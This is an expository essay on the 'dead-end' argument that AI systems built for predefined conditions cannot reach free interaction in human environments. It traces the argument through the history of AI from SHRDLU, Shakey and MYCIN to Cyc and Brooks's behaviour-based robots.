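# Why AI built for predefined conditions struggles with free interaction in human environments

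## Predefined conditions, free interaction and the dead-end argument

Many robots and AI programs work only in conditions that their designers or training data fixed in advance. A welding arm in a car plant, for example, does its job as long as each part arrives where the engineers planned. An old argument in artificial intelligence holds that no amount of improvement to such machines will produce a robot that can interact freely with people and objects in ordinary surroundings such as a kitchen or a hospital ward. Critics were already making versions of this argument in the 1960s, when AI programs did well in small artificial domains called microworlds, and researchers still disagree about it.

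A dishwasher operates under predefined conditions. Somebody scrapes the plates, stands them in the racks and shuts the door, and the machine sprays them with hot water on a timer. It never has to find a plate or tell one from other objects. A household helper has to do both. Some plates may be under a newspaper, someone may still want the half-full glass, a toddler may be holding the spoon, and the clean dishes have to go into cupboards that the family arranges in its own way.

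Engineers call the space within which a robot can work successfully its envelope. *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems* (2014) gives the example of an arm with three degrees of freedom at every joint, whose envelope lies inside a sphere around the base with a radius equal to the length of the straightened arm. A system's *operating envelope* extends this idea to the whole range of conditions, such as lighting, clutter, objects and speeds, within which it works as intended. Makers of driverless cars declare this range in writing as an operational design domain. A system is *brittle* if it does well inside its envelope but fails badly just outside it.

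The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks successful AI depends heavily on *enveloping*, in which people shape the surroundings to suit the machine. His *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019) describes the dishwasher as a box built around simple capacities, and Amazon's robotic warehouses as buildings designed the same way. He finds a self-driving airport shuttle plausible, but less so a self-driving version of his village's school bus, whose driver has to cope with snowy country roads without signals or satellite coverage. Loke (2019), in *Towards Robotic Things in Society*, calls the practice "terraforming" and adds the example of beacons that let robots locate themselves precisely in a shopping mall.

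Floridi expects the same in the home. A team at Carlos III University of Madrid built TEO, a robot that is 1.8 metres tall, weighs about 80 kilograms and can iron a shirt if somebody first puts it on the board. Floridi doubts that such androids are the future and expects boxes that take in wrinkled clothes and return ironed ones. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is somewhat sceptical, companies that build humanoids are instead betting that a robot with a human body plan can work in surroundings built for humans and do everything that humans do there.

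If Floridi is right, the dead-end argument could be sound but hardly matter, because people would get their shirts ironed without the robot it rules out. But enveloping has a drawback. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) had already warned that machines might come to shape people's surroundings, and that people would then adjust to the machines because nothing else would work.

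### Five things a designer can fix

How far a setting is predefined is a matter of degree, and it helps to take five things separately.

| | Chess program | Factory arm | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and their states | Up to 32 pieces on 64 squares, always in full view | A few known parts in known positions | Whatever the household owns, including things it bought yesterday |
| Actions | The legal moves | A programmed set of motions | Open: lifting, wiping, opening, waiting, asking |
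| Goals | Checkmate, or failing that a draw | One result per workstation | Several people's wishes, which clash and change |
| People's behaviour | One opponent, who can only make legal moves | A fence keeps people out | People walk past, interrupt, help and get in the way |
| Where a task begins and ends | Starting position to end of game | Part in, part out | Often unclear: when is a room tidy? |

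Chess is the extreme case of predefined conditions. Floridi points out that its rules came before the game and generate every legal move, whereas the rules of football came after people were already kicking a ball about and only limited what they did. A chess program can therefore generate its own training games. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules alone and played 44 million of them in nine hours, while a standard collection of games from the whole history of chess holds about 6.3 million. No set of rules generates everything that can happen in a family kitchen while excluding everything that can't.

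Factories get a similar result by physical means. According to a teaching page from Lancaster University, industrial robots mostly work in fenced areas, on tasks with finite options at one workstation. In *Software variability in service robotics*, García, Strüber and colleagues (2022) contrast these with service robots, which assist people in hotels and hospitals and often face uncertain surroundings. Many robots fall in between. A hospital delivery robot may have a fixed goal and a fixed set of rooms, but still meet a corridor full of people who haven't been told how to act around it.

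Some activities have no goal, a further difficulty that the row on goals doesn't show. Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* quotes the AI researcher and writer David Chapman on dancing, where nobody wins or loses and there is no problem to solve. Keeping an old man company and playing with a child are somewhat similar. In this argument, *free interaction* means acting with people and things when nobody has fixed any of the five conditions beforehand.

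### Why listing the cases fails

Preparing a robot for every situation in advance quickly becomes impractical, because each new factor multiplies the number of situations. Suppose a designer describes kitchens by ten factors, such as the lighting, the clutter on the counter and the material of the cup, and allows each factor five values. If the factors vary independently, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, situations. At one test a minute, day and night, testing each once would take more than eighteen years. With an eleventh five-value factor, it would take about ninety-three.

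The number alone proves less than it seems to. If the right response to the lighting never depends on the cup, the designer can handle each factor separately and write fifty rules. Ordinary places often allow this. Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* catalogues the ways everyday life keeps one decision from interfering with another: people do different jobs in different places, they own enough bowls, and a screwdriver does not stay attached to the last screw it turned.

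But factors do interact. García and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person carry heavy equipment and also has software to avoid collisions. Each feature may work well alone, but when both are running, the carrying software can override the command to brake because it is instructed to keep to the same path as the person.

The count also assumes that somebody already knew the ten factors. Stefik (2024), in *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)*, lists seventeen things that can complicate feeding a strawberry to a disabled person, such as whether the stem is off, whether the berry squashes under the fork, whether the person is about to cough, and whether a fly might land on the food. Even if each were a plain yes or no, they would give 131,072 combinations, and Stefik notes that the list is not exhaustive. A designer with unlimited time could prepare for every combination and still have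 nothing ready for a factor that isn't on the list.

### What training data covers

Machine learning offers an alternative to the list. Engineers collect examples and fit a *policy* to them, a rule for choosing the system's next action from what it observes. They rely on the policy to handle situations that fall between the examples. The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of situations the examples came from.

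Engineers usually test a trained policy on examples held out from training. This test assumes that new cases will come from the same distribution as the training examples, P. If the held-out examples are independent draws from P, the policy's average error on them approaches its true average error under P as their number grows. But if the robot works in a home where situations follow a different distribution, Q, the relevant measure is its average error under Q. No number of draws from P can determine that error without knowledge of how P and Q are related. A difference between the two distributions is called a *distribution shift*.

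The shift need not involve new kinds of situations. A hypothetical policy picks up cups correctly 99% of the time in bright kitchens and 50% of the time in dim ones. If 98% of the training and test kitchens are bright, it scores 98.02% on the test. In a home where the light is dim four-fifths of the time, the same policy succeeds on only 59.8% of its attempts, even though the training data included every kind of situation found there. A glass table that appears nowhere in the data is a worse case, because the test score gives no basis for estimating how often the policy will succeed.

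*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar distinction. It defines *robustness* as the ability to handle new points from a known distribution, given plenty of examples from it. *Flexibility* is the ability to handle a broad category of tasks and environments, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. One of the paper's examples is a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The paper also distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. The second kind is a stricter test, because a developer who anticipates a problem can build in the solution.

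### The argument in four steps

Different critics have made different parts of the dead-end argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A restricted system relies on regularities that its designers or its data have fixed.
2. Human environments break those regularities in ways that nobody can list beforehand.
3. Adding cases does not give a system the ability to handle cases missing from the list.
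4. So progress on restricted systems does not add up to free interaction, and a robot capable of it needs a different design.

The history of AI gives some support to the claim about reliance. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) reports that early programs tended to fail on examples their programmers had not anticipated, and that some programmers responded by narrowing the domain until they could make all the relevant knowledge explicit. Learning did not remove the dependence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes how neural networks pick up shortcuts, which are statistical associations in the training data that lead to correct answers for the wrong reasons. To refute this premise, one would have to take a system built for a restricted setting, remove the regularities one by one (the lighting, the positions of objects, the wording of instructions),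 and show that its performance hardly changes.

To support the claim that homes break regularities in ways nobody can list, Stefik asks how a cleaning robot would know where a particular family puts used towels, or which plants a garden's owner counts as weeds. Agre and Horswill instead describe conventions that make surroundings predictable. Grocery stores keep butter in the dairy section, and a tongue depressor is clean if it is in its paper wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin. People have, in effect, already enveloped their surroundings for one another, and a robot could rely on the same conventions. Recording what happens in one home after another, and counting how often a new kind of situation appears, would help to decide between the two views. If new kinds almost never appear by the thousandth home, somebody could have written a complete or nearly complete list after all.

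The dead-end argument depends mostly on its third premise, about adding cases. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, had a reason for accepting it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had proposed giving programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that are normally relevant. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) objects that a program would need another frame to recognise that it is at a birthday party, then another to pick out that frame, and so on without end.

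That regress is a problem for explicit lists of facts. Learned policies do not have to look anything up in a frame, so the premise needs separate support for them. *Deep Learning* (2018) offered some, reporting that the field then had no general solution to the problem of generalising outside the training space. It did not prove that no solution exists. Success in situations new to both a system and its developers would count against the premise, more strongly if success rose with the variety of the training data. Such tests are hard to run cleanly, because developers may not know everything in an enormous training set.

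The conclusion about progress draws on the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's idea of the first-step fallacy, the mistaken belief that any improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Dreyfus also called the approach behind Pengi, a program that guided a player through a video game of penguins and ice blocks, "a dead end", because the game fixed in advance everything that could be relevant. He granted that Phil Agre, one of Pengi's two programmers, never claimed to be on the way to building a human being.

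*A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) states that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting ultimate success. This identifies a faulty inference, but it does not show that restricted systems will never succeed. The analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because everyone already knows that trees do not reach the moon, but whether restricted systems can reach free interaction is still in dispute.

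### A strong reading and a weak one

On the *strong* reading, no extension of a restricted system will ever be enough for free interaction, however many cases or however much data or computing power is added. On the *weak* reading, the gap between restricted systems and free interaction is real, but enough breadth could close it. In 2021, Mitchell described an open debate between researchers who thought more network layers and training data might bring understanding and others who thought something more fundamental was missing. Stefik is closer to the weak reading, but he thinks robots need varied experience of sensing, acting and collaborating with people rather than more of the usual data. He recommends building large general-purpose models from that experience.

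Different evidence would count against each reading. A single robot developed by extending a restricted system would refute the strong reading if it coped reliably with ordinary homes. A video of one successful evening would not be enough. Brooks's rule of thumb, which Stefik quotes, is that robot technologies need ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before they work 99.9% of the time. No number of failures can prove the strong reading, because its opponents can always ask for more data. Failures could count against the weak reading if performance in unfamiliar homes stopped improving while the number and variety of training homes kept growing, because breadth would then seem unlikely to close the gap.

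Both tests depend on what counts as an extension. If engineers replace hand-written rules with a network trained on data from thousands of homes, a critic can call it the different design the argument demanded and an enthusiast can call it the old programme on a larger scale, so the result cannot refute either of them. A fair test has to define an extension in advance, for instance as a change in only the amount and variety of the data, with the same architecture and training method.

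## Toy worlds and expert systems, 1966 to 1987

In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a large, government-funded effort to translate languages by computer had failed. Terry Winograd, who completed a doctorate at MIT a few years later, thought this was because the programs held no information about what the sentences meant to describe. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) gives the example of city councilmen who refused some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. Here "they" are the councilmen, but if the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" are the women. A translator into French has to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun, and grammar alone doesn't settle the choice, so the translator also needs some knowledge of councilmen.

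Nobody could write down everything that might bear on such choices, so Winograd chose toy blocks on a table, a subject small enough for him to describe in full. Microworlds appealed to researchers because they could supply all the relevant knowledge and then study how a program should combine it with grammar and reasoning. Winograd expected the methods to carry over to other subjects, even though the facts about blocks would not. He wrote that his language programs did not depend on any particular subject and that people had already adapted them to other uses. He hoped the techniques would also help with vision, mathematics and game playing, which likewise require a program to combine large amounts of knowledge.

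### SHRDLU's table

Winograd's program, SHRDLU, controlled a robot arm above a table of coloured blocks. According to *SHRDLU the Robot*, the arm and the table were simulations. A person typed instructions and watched the arm move on a screen.

In one of Winograd's examples, the user tells SHRDLU to pick up a block bigger than the one it is holding and put it in the box. SHRDLU looks up the words in its dictionary and uses its grammar to group them into phrases. Other routines check whether each phrase makes sense as it forms, so the program can drop a bad reading early. "The one" has to stand for a block. The "it" in "put it in the box" could mean the bigger block or the block already in the hand, and the program chooses based on the structure of the sentence, the conversation so far and the objects in the scene. A deductive system called PLANNER then finds a block that fits the description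 and works out the necessary movements, including putting down the block in the hand. Afterwards the user can ask why the arm moved something, because the program keeps a record of its goals.

Winograd had supplied nearly everything this required. SHRDLU had a vocabulary of about 200 words, an extensive grammar of English, hand-written rules about how blocks behave and how to move them, and a list of every object in the scene. It had no camera, so the list could never differ from what was on the table. Only the user's wording was fairly open, within the limits of the vocabulary. Winograd said he had designed the blocks more to give the program something to talk about than to simulate a robot realistically. SHRDLU's success is therefore good evidence about language in a known setting, but not about robots.

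### Shakey's rooms

Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a physical robot with wheels and a camera, between 1966 and 1972. It operated in a few rooms containing large blocks. A simple task for it was to bring a box from the next room.

Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, started with a list of facts: the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and a door connects the two rooms. It also had a list of actions, each with the preconditions that had to be true before the robot could perform it and the facts that the action would make true or false. To get the box into room 1, the robot could push it through the door, but the robot had to be in room 2 first. So the plan was to go through the door into room 2, then push the box into room 1.

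Shakey's designers had fixed the kinds of object, the available actions and the terms for stating a goal. They had also prepared the rooms, using plain surfaces and painted blocks whose edges the camera could find. Unlike SHRDLU's simulated arm, Shakey had to deal with wheels that slipped and blocks that were not quite where it had recorded them. It could check its progress and make a new plan when a step failed, but the new plan still had to use the same short list of objects and actions.

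### Are microworlds pieces of the human world?

Hubert Dreyfus objected that a microworld is not a small piece of the human world. A child playing with blocks builds a house for a doll, knocks over her brother's tower and has to clear up before supper. Understanding blocks as she does takes some understanding of toys, brothers and supper, which a program that stores only each block's shape, size, colour and position lacks. Dreyfus argued that researchers could not supply this understanding by joining a blocks world to a restaurant world and a hospital world, because what people do in restaurants and hospitals already depends on a shared background that the designers left out of every microworld. The subtitle of *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (Dreyfus, 1981) describes AI as "at an impasse".

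*Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (Dreyfus, 1998), a set of notes on a later talk, gives a shorter version of the objection. It describes microworlds as areas that researchers turned to because problems there do not depend on common sense. If researchers choose microworlds this way, even a thousand of them would leave out the main difficulty, which is common sense.

Seymour Papert, who supervised Winograd's thesis, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions and did not care about the quality of the arguments. The same caution applies to criticism of SHRDLU. The program obviously lacked any understanding of family life, but that alone does not show that nobody could have extended it.

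A respectable defence of microworlds is that every science begins with simplified cases. Galileo rolled balls down smooth ramps and ignored air resistance as far as he could. Later physicists accounted for it, and nobody now thinks he was wrong to start with the simpler case.

The defence works if researchers can put back what they left out without losing what they had learned. They can in physics, where the law for a falling ball still holds when somebody adds a term for drag. SHRDLU's record is mixed. Researchers could reuse its parser for a new subject, but they had to write out the knowledge of that subject by hand, and the rules about blocks were no help. Winograd eventually gave up on AI, according to *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, as the problem of common-sense knowledge remained unsolved for twenty years. His change of mind isn't proof, but planning programs provide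 a better test, because researchers worked out exactly what happens to them when the blocks become slightly more realistic.

### What an action leaves alone, and what can prevent it

To make a plan, a program has to predict the state of the world after each action. Suppose it has the rule that pushing a box through a door puts the box in the next room. In ordinary logic, this rule doesn't imply that the lamp stays on or that the other boxes stay where they are, so someone has to state those facts as well. With 20 actions and 500 facts, this could take 10,000 statements, nearly all of them about things the action doesn't change. The *frame problem* is the difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged without writing it all out.

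STRIPS avoided it by a simple rule. If S is the set of facts that are true before an action, D the set of facts the action makes false and A the set it makes true, then the facts afterwards are

S′ = (S − D) ∪ A.

Everything that is not in D or A stays as it was. This avoids listing everything an action leaves unchanged, but it works only if D and A together contain every change. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) describes a block b sitting on a block a. When a robot moves a to another room, b goes with it. If the description of the action mentions only a, the program's records will still show b in the old room, resting on a block that is no longer there. Adding b to the description fixes this case, but the description will be wrong if there is a third block on b, or nothing on a.

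The *qualification problem* concerns an action's preconditions rather than its effects. Consider the rule that a person with a rowing boat can use it to cross a river. In 1980 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that the oars and rowlocks must also be present, unbroken and compatible with each other. Even with those conditions added, the rule is still wrong, because the boat may leak or be chained to a post, and anyone can always think of another condition. A robot that checked every condition before setting out might also take hours to start.

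McCarthy proposed letting the program assume that the only obstacles are those it can infer from its stored facts. People seem to do something similar, and the assumption gets the robot into the boat. But a program with no representation of chains will treat a chained boat as free. The program no longer has to rule out every obstacle one by one, but somebody still has to give it the means to describe whichever obstacle turns up.

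### What Chapman proved

Even with a complete list of facts and actions, planning can be awkward. Suppose block c is on top of block a, and block b is by itself on the table. The goal is to put a on b and b on c, moving one block at a time. A planner that puts b on c first gets stuck, because a is now underneath both of them. If it takes c off and puts a on b first, it can't move b. The solution is to move c to the table, then b onto c, then a onto b, so the planner has to start on one goal, achieve the other, and then finish the first. Planners of the mid-1970s found such solutions by fixing the order of steps only when necessary.

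David Chapman, then at MIT, wrote a program called TWEAK that did this in a cleaned-up form, and he proved several theorems about it. He published them in a 1985 report and a 1987 journal article with the same title. Under its strict assumptions, each action has a fixed list of effects that is the same in every situation, and no indirect effects. Nothing goes wrong during execution, and only the planner's own actions change anything.

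Under these assumptions, any plan that TWEAK produces will work. If TWEAK reports failure or runs forever, no plan exists. The proof relies on a test that determines whether a fact is certain to be true at a given point in a plan, however the remaining steps are ordered. Ten unordered steps can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Chapman's test doesn't need to check each arrangement, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

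He also proved that no procedure can determine, for every problem of this kind, whether a plan exists. The proof turns any computation into a planning problem that has a solution only if the computation stops, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a computation will stop. Chapman noted that his proof needs an infinite list of facts in the starting situation and shows that the shortest plan can be arbitrarily long. A second version uses a finite list but lets an action's effects depend on the situation. Neither version gives much reason to think that getting a box from the next room is hard.

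Chapman's *intractability theorem* is his result that bears most on the defence of simplified cases. Suppose that block d has room for two blocks on top, and that a plan contains three steps, in no fixed order, which put a, b and c on d. TWEAK tests whether there will be room for a by checking the other steps one at a time. Putting b on d leaves a space for a, and so does putting c on d, so the test finds no problem, although b and c together fill the block. To catch such cases, a planner might have to consider every combination of steps, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra step. Chapman proved that once the effects of actions can depend on the situation, or can be indirect, checking whether a fact is guaranteed in a partly ordered plan becomes *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow.

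This seems to weaken the defence, because the method that Chapman had just proved correct no longer works when blocks have room for two others, a world still far simpler than a kitchen. He called TWEAK "almost useless as a real-world planner" and thought the same restrictions affected nearly all planners of its type.

But the theorem is about checking plans whose steps are still partly unordered, which a planner doesn't have to do. In *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, Kambhampati and Nau (1996) point out that a planner can instead pick one complete order for the steps, check it quickly, and stop if the plan works. They cite an analysis by Erol and colleagues in which allowing conditional actions did not change the complexity of planning itself, and a working planner, UCPOP, that handled such actions. They confirmed Chapman's test for whether a fact is guaranteed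 to be true, but found a mistake in his companion test for whether a fact could *possibly* be true. Many researchers had concluded from his theorem that planners which leave the order open could not handle richer actions, and Kambhampati and Nau think this belief held the field back.

So planning research did put back something it had left out, in line with the defence. But the addition was a richer description of actions, which the designer still had to write, so UCPOP does not help a robot that meets an object nobody has described.

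Chapman's theorems assume that nothing unexpected happens, so they don't show, as Nautilus claims in introducing him, that no feasible, general method could let AI plan for all contingencies. He discussed unexpected events separately, as an open problem, and remarked that in a world with tigers in it a robot can't always wait for trouble and then make a new plan. The theorems are also about the worst case. They would apply equally to a person who tried to solve every possible planning problem correctly, yet people manage everyday tasks such as making breakfast. Chapman suggested that people do this by improvising, trying something easy and correcting it when it fails. For machines, he listed three ways around his own theorem: researchers could hope that the cases that arise in practice are easy, which he doubted; accept plans that sometimes fail; or give up on a single method for every domain.

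### MYCIN and the cholera patient

Other researchers wrote programs for real but narrow specialities instead of toy problems. According to the notes on Dreyfus's lecture, Edward Feigenbaum proposed setting aside general intelligence and concentrating on the knowledge of experts. The best-known result was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial blood infections. It asked about the patient's symptoms and test results, accepted single words or standard phrases as answers, and applied hand-written if-then rules to recommend antibiotics.

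McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists in bacterial disease. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* argues, however, that expert systems in general do not become as good as experts. The two accounts may differ partly because the specialists in the comparison McCarthy reports had to work in the same way as the program, which presumably meant without their usual contact with the patient.

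McCarthy then describes what happens if a user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because cholera kills through fluid loss.

MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Its rules led from the findings straight to a treatment, without predicting what would happen to the patient afterwards. McCarthy wrote in *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984) that no system he knew of could properly represent two processes going on at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid.

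Adding a rule about fluids for cholera patients would have been easy and would have saved this patient, but the program would still have been unable to work out that other treatments might come too late. McCarthy also doubted that if-then rules were the right form for everyday knowledge. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they use this knowledge to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain one they have just heard. A rule like MYCIN's would capture only one of these uses.

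McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limits. MYCIN had both faults. It was finished before scientists identified the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, so it could only reject the name as an unrecognised response, which was inconvenient but harmless. Its cholera advice was more dangerous, because nothing in the output suggested that the case was outside the program's competence.

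McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits. A doctor would know that the patient also needed other treatment. The experts he asked disagreed about whether the program was fit to sell, and it never went into routine use. In Floridi's terms, the doctor was part of the envelope. A robot that nursed patients by itself would have nobody to supply that common sense.

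### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought the programs simply needed more knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. An expert system could then use general facts, such as that people die if they lose too much water, when a problem fell outside its speciality. *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (Dreyfus, 1998) places Cyc in the tradition of Marvin Minsky's frames. According to these lecture notes, Minsky once thought about 100,000 facts would be enough for common sense, but a generation later he called AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

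The notes also show why it is difficult to know when to stop. For example, the rule that somebody who already has a particular thing will not want another as a present is false of dollar bills, marbles and biscuits. But a child can have too many marbles, and one giant biscuit may be enough unless the recipient has an unusual appetite for them. Cyc's builders therefore treated most of their rules as true only by default, and divided the collection into contexts so that a statement could hold in one and fail in another. This made exceptions manageable, but somebody had to think of them first.

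Over the following decades Cyc grew to tens of millions of facts and rules, hundreds of times Minsky's early figure. It found paying customers for particular jobs, but nobody has shown that it provides the general common sense Lenat was aiming for, and most AI researchers turned to systems that learn from data. Estimates of how much knowledge would be enough have not held up well, though a supporter can still say that Cyc needed more. Cyc is also weak evidence about robots, because it consists of statements, and no number of statements about wet glasses would give a robot the skill of holding one.

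### How far this evidence reaches

The record of programs built from hand-written facts and rules strongly supports the first premise of the dead-end argument, that restricted systems rely on regularities somebody has fixed. Support for the second premise, that nobody can list in advance how ordinary surroundings will break those regularities, is only moderate, because a list that keeps growing may still have an end.

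The third premise, about adding cases, fits MYCIN and Cyc well but fits planners less well. Researchers extended planners by changing how the programs represented actions, and they kept much of what they had learned from stacking blocks. Work on microworlds therefore contributed to later planners, but it did not lead to a program that could deal with things its designers had not described.

This evidence doesn't settle the question for systems that learn. In the 2016 Nautilus interview, Chapman said that the dominant approach of the 1970s and 1980s "did definitively fail" because nobody can make an entirely accurate model of a world that contains things like blueberry jam, which has no particular shape. He did not apply that judgment to deep learning, which uses statistical models, and said its limits were still to be discovered. The evidence also covers little about physical bodies, since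 of these systems, only Shakey had to deal with real objects. Rodney Brooks came to think that Shakey's reliance on a detailed internal model was the mistake.

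## Robots that act in offices and museums without a full model, 1986 to 2000

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, thought that researchers who simplify a robot's world do the hard part of its work themselves. One of his examples was an old planning puzzle in which a hungry person has to stand on a chair to reach some bananas. The researcher reduces the room to a few terms such as PERSON, CHAIR and BANANAS, so the program doesn't have to interpret a photograph of the room and only has to put the steps in order. Brooks thought that the intelligence lay in picking out the relevant facts, which depend on the task. As he points out in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), anyone who wants to know whether the bananas are rotten needs a different description.

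He also worried that a robot's parts would come to depend on features of a simplified world. If the robot lives among plain painted blocks, the program that finds edges may come to depend on the paint, the program that builds the map on those edges, and the planner on that map. When the robot moves to an ordinary office, its engineers may have to rebuild all three. This adds to the dead-end argument an explanation, missing from the example of the monkey in the tree, of how progress on restricted systems could fail to add up. These dependencies won't always form, and engineers can catch some of them by testing each part outside the laboratory early on.

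Brooks wanted to build complete "creatures", however simple, and run them in ordinary surroundings from the start. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) divides a robot into activities that run in parallel, each linked to the world through its own sensing and action, rather than into perception, planning and movement, as most designers did. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot built this way has little need for an internal description of the room, because it can look again.

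Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers can study complete agents in real surroundings without robots, by using operating systems or databases, where experiments are cheaper. This is a reasonable point about AI in general, but software experiments don't help much with kitchens, where a robot has to handle wet glasses and avoid toddlers.

### Three layers in a corridor

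Brooks published his design, the *subsumption architecture*, in 1986. An engineer builds one layer of behaviour, tests it until it works, and adds another on top without removing the first. Each layer is a network of simple programs that react to sensor readings, messages and timers.

The group's first robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers. The lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance, and added the pushes together to get a direction. A separate reflex halted the robot if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away. The second layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the pushes. The third looked for distant places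 and tried to head for them.

Suppose Allen is wandering down the middle of a corridor when a person approaches. For illustration, give its forward drive a strength of 1, and let an object *d* metres away push it away with a strength of 1/*d*². The pushes from the two walls cancel. When the person is 1.5 metres away, 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, the push is 0.44, with components of 0.38 backwards and 0.22 to the right. That leaves 0.62 forward and 0.22 to the right, so Allen turns about 20 degrees to the right. As it nears the right-hand wall, the wall pushes harder and straightens its path. If the person steps directly in front, the reflex stops the robot from driving forward but still lets it turn.

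If the third layer was steering Allen toward the far end of the corridor, it detects from the turning of the wheels that the robot has left its course and sends a correction, without any information about why the robot swerved. Once the person has gone, the push stops and Allen continues on its way.

Shakey would have had to add the person to its list of facts and make a new plan. Allen has no such list to update, so the frame problem hardly arises. But without one, Allen can't wait for somebody who has promised to come back.

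The layers settled conflicts by *suppression*, in which a message from a higher layer briefly replaced one from a lower layer. In the later robots the replacement lasted two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If the exploring layer broke down, the robot went back to wandering and still avoided people.

### Herbert and the soda cans

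*MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987) reports that the MIT project began in January 1985 and had four working robots by November 1987. Two of the robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars with four sensors each, and their whole control program fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. They chased moving objects and stopped just short of them, although no part of the program was designed to keep that distance. It resulted from one layer driving the car toward the object and another stopping the car to avoid a collision.

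Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around the laboratory's offices looking for empty soda cans on people's desks. It found cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm and took them home using a compass. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, Jonathan Connell's report on the robot, describes more than 40 independent behaviours spread over 24 small processors. Fifteen of the behaviours controlled the arm, as Connell explains in *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (1988).

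These behaviours did not send one another messages. The can finder drove Herbert up to a can and stopped. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started to reach when the wheels stopped turning. When the arm's own sensors found the can, the arm moved the hand until the can was between its two fingers. The can then broke an infrared beam, and the hand closed. Since the hand closed whenever anything broke the beam, a person could hand Herbert a can, and the arm would pull back as if it had found the can itself.

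This was impressive behaviour for a robot that remembered almost nothing for longer than a few seconds. Connell ran Herbert in an unmodified office with people moving about, conditions that neither SHRDLU nor Shakey faced. Of the five things a designer can fix, Herbert's designers left open the layout of the room and the movements of the people. They still fixed its goal, its actions and the one kind of object it collected. Nobody could ask it to leave the can on the left because somebody was still drinking from it. Brooks's description of Herbert in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* gives no count of successes and failures, so it is better evidence that such a robot can work than of how often Herbert did.

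When people bet Brooks that some change to the surroundings would make his robots go wrong, he accused them of "puzzlitis", a taste for obscure cases. He argued that such cases are rare and that handling them makes a robot more complicated and less reliable. This is sensible advice about any one case, but if a home has a thousand possible oddities, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on a given day, at least one will occur on 63% of days.

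### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) recalls that in the 1960s a computer with a camera and an arm took hours to find and move a few white blocks on a black tabletop, and did it unreliably.

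His explanation is partly evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved well left more offspring, while people began doing long division only recently. Seeing feels easy because human brains are so good at it. Brooks used the same history to argue that once an animal can move about and react, language and expert knowledge are "all rather simple". He dated the first fish and vertebrates to about 550 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago.

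Evolutionary time is a poor measure of engineering difficulty, though. Photosynthetic plants took a billion years to appear on the same timeline, but that doesn't mean solar panels are harder to design than language. Brooks himself considered that progress might have sped up because symbols were the crucial invention, in which case AI could start with them. He answered that robots built around symbols had performed worse than his own. In 1990 this was fair evidence about moving through rooms, but not about language.

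Moravec also blamed slow computers. The retina processes about a million regions of an image ten times a second. If a computer needs at least a hundred instructions to process each region once, matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions a second. Research robots ran at about one million a second for decades, until speeds rose a thousandfold in the 1990s. If Moravec was right, Shakey's designers may have had decent ideas but a computer far too slow for them, and the dead-end argument would wrongly attribute a hardware problem to their design.

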